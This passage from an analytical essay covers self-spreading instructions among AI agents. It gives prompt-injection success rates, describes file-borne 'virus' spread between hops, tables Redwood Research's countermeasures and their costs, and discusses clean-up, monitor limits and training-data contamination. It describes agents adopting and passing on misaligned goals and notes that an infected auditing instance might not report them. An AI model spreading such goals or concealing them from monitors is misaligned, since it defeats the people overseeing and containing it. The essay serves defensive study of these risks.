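Instructions usually spread between agents by indirect injection, through files, web pages or tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that these attacks succeeded on average 3.8% of the time against Sol, 3.3% against Terra and 2.9% against Luna. But the file-borne virus reached a second hop in 57% of runs on Luna, after a long search for wording that worked on that model. A low average over many attacks therefore doesn't show how well the best one works. Even at 2.9% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would have about a 77% chance of at least one success.

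### Redwood Research's countermeasures

These defences mostly look for an instruction or an untrusted source. Redwood Research proposes measures that could also limit a goal that nobody planted, mainly by reducing how much instances share:

| Measure | How it could limit the spread | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory banks | A bad note reaches only the instances that share its bank | Useful lessons stay in one bank too, so other groups must learn them again |
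| Periodic resets | Notes have less time to accumulate | Any useful memories added since the last clean version |
| Instances without memory | Earlier instances can't influence them through stored notes | They can't draw on past work or learn from old mistakes |
| A monitor without the agent's memory | A goal in the memory can't influence the monitor | The monitor may lack the context to recognise a bad action, and costs more to run |
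| Repeated audits during use | Auditors can find a goal that was absent or rare at release | Staff time and computing power that the next model may need |
| Memory in readable text | People and other models can inspect it | Some performance, if memories stored as numbers work better |

More frequent resets give more protection but lose more useful information. If one agent picks up a bad goal and the number of affected agents doubles every week, a reset after four weeks would catch the spread at 16 agents, and a reset after ten weeks at 1,024. But a reset works only if it covers every copy of the goal. Separate memory banks have a similar weakness, since a shared codebase can carry a note from one group of agents to another.

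A monitor without the agent's memory takes a lot of computation because it can't reuse the agent's processing of its context. TechSpot reports an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the estimate isn't specific to monitors without the agent's memory.

In the audit-log example, such a monitor might catch the problem, but it could also raise false alarms about unusual actions the company had approved. A developer could run one monitor with the project file and one without, then review the cases where they disagree. The developer would have to pay to run both.

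Redwood Research also suggests that, if the model was mostly well behaved at release, a fresh instance of it could search the memory for signs of a spreading goal or write test memories for an audit. But an instance that found the goal persuasive might not report it. Developers could also track how often agents refer to each memory, which doesn't depend on an instance's honesty, although agents would refer to useful notes often too.

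Redwood Research proposes using the model in this way, repeating audits and adding a monitor without memory. It thinks these measures could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability, but its essay includes no experiments to support that estimate. The measures are easier for a company that controls all its agents than for thousands of people who each run their own.

### Restarting from clean text

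As Redwood Research notes, a developer can almost always return a model to its initial state. If a payload has spread only through files, the developer can stop the instances, restore the files from before the payload appeared, and start again with the same weights. The developer can't do this to a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

A restart has to cover nearly all the infected agents at once. In Zhang and colleagues' projection with five contacts per cycle, cleaning half of the infected agents in every cycle still left 37% to 58% infected, depending on the model, because cleaned agents could catch the worm again. Papadopoulos and colleagues also expect a payload to return if most infected agents aren't reset together, unless something like the warning protects them. Adding the warning during the clean-up would therefore make sense.

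Resetting the agents' memories isn't enough if they share files. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments, assistants could catch the virus again from the next infected file they read. Waiting didn't help either, because about 100% of the 1,473 infected assistants kept the goal in memory for up to 15 time steps. Some chains produced no new infections for more than 20 steps and then resumed, so a developer who saw no new cases for a while could easily conclude too soon that the clean-up had worked.

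The speed of the response also matters. According to TechSpot, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and must pause the activity if nobody can rule out a breach within another 30 minutes, so a pause could take an hour. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent passed the worm on just under two minutes after receiving it. At that pace, the worm could make about 30 hops in an hour.

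OpenAI's 35-second halt would then stop the instances, but someone would still have to find the payload in their files before restarting them. Checking all 70,000 messages and files on the board that METR studied would take one person nearly 600 hours at 30 seconds each. Deleting everything would be faster but would destroy useful work and evidence of what happened.

### When text leaves the developer's systems

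The advantage of text over weights shrinks once other people hold copies:

| | Copied weights | Text on the developer's systems | Text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can delete it | Whoever holds each copy | The developer | Each company, website or user that has a copy |
| Can a model provider intervene? | Not on a machine it doesn't control | Yes | Only for agents that use its hosted models |
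| What a missed copy can do | Run the same model again on suitable hardware | Influence the next agent that reads it | Influence agents on any susceptible model |

Deleted text often survives in backups and version histories. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that researchers found on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and an agent could have found the same text there. A payload in an archive does nothing until an agent reads it, but a routine restoration from backup could put it back into use.

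A company can clean its own files, but it has to ask other companies to clean theirs. It may not know which of them received the text, and telling them could mean admitting to an incident. If their agents use a hosted model, the provider can help by blocking the text or training the model to reject it. If their agents use open-weight models on the companies' own machines, no provider can shut off access, and each company has to find and remove the text or replace the model.

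Even so, text depends on a model that will follow it, so a payload that worked on last year's agents may fail when their owners switch to a more resistant model. Copied weights don't have this weakness, because a stolen copy of last year's model will work just as it did before.

People can keep text in circulation too, as they did when they pasted chatbot personas from one model into another. But much of today's spread seems to depend on a few active sources. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 700,000 Moltbook posts made up to March 2026 and found about 2,000 apparent attempts to start a self-spreading message. In the most prominent case, seven accounts with synchronized posts produced most of the activity. A few other agents joined in, but they stopped soon after those accounts did. In cases like this, removing the main source may be enough to stop the spread.

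The hardest copies to remove may be those that enter a later model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added documents about misaligned AI to a model's early training. On questions related to those documents, the model chose the misaligned answer 51% of the time, up from 45%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that today's agents already learn from discussions of AI risk, including descriptions of AIs that escape human control.

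The experiment shows that text can change how a later model behaves, but not that a particular payload would survive training, because the added documents described misbehaviour and contained no instructions to spread anything. Restarting that model with clean files wouldn't undo the change, so the developer would have to train it further or return to an earlier version. If the developer had already published the weights, people could keep using copies that nobody could recall.
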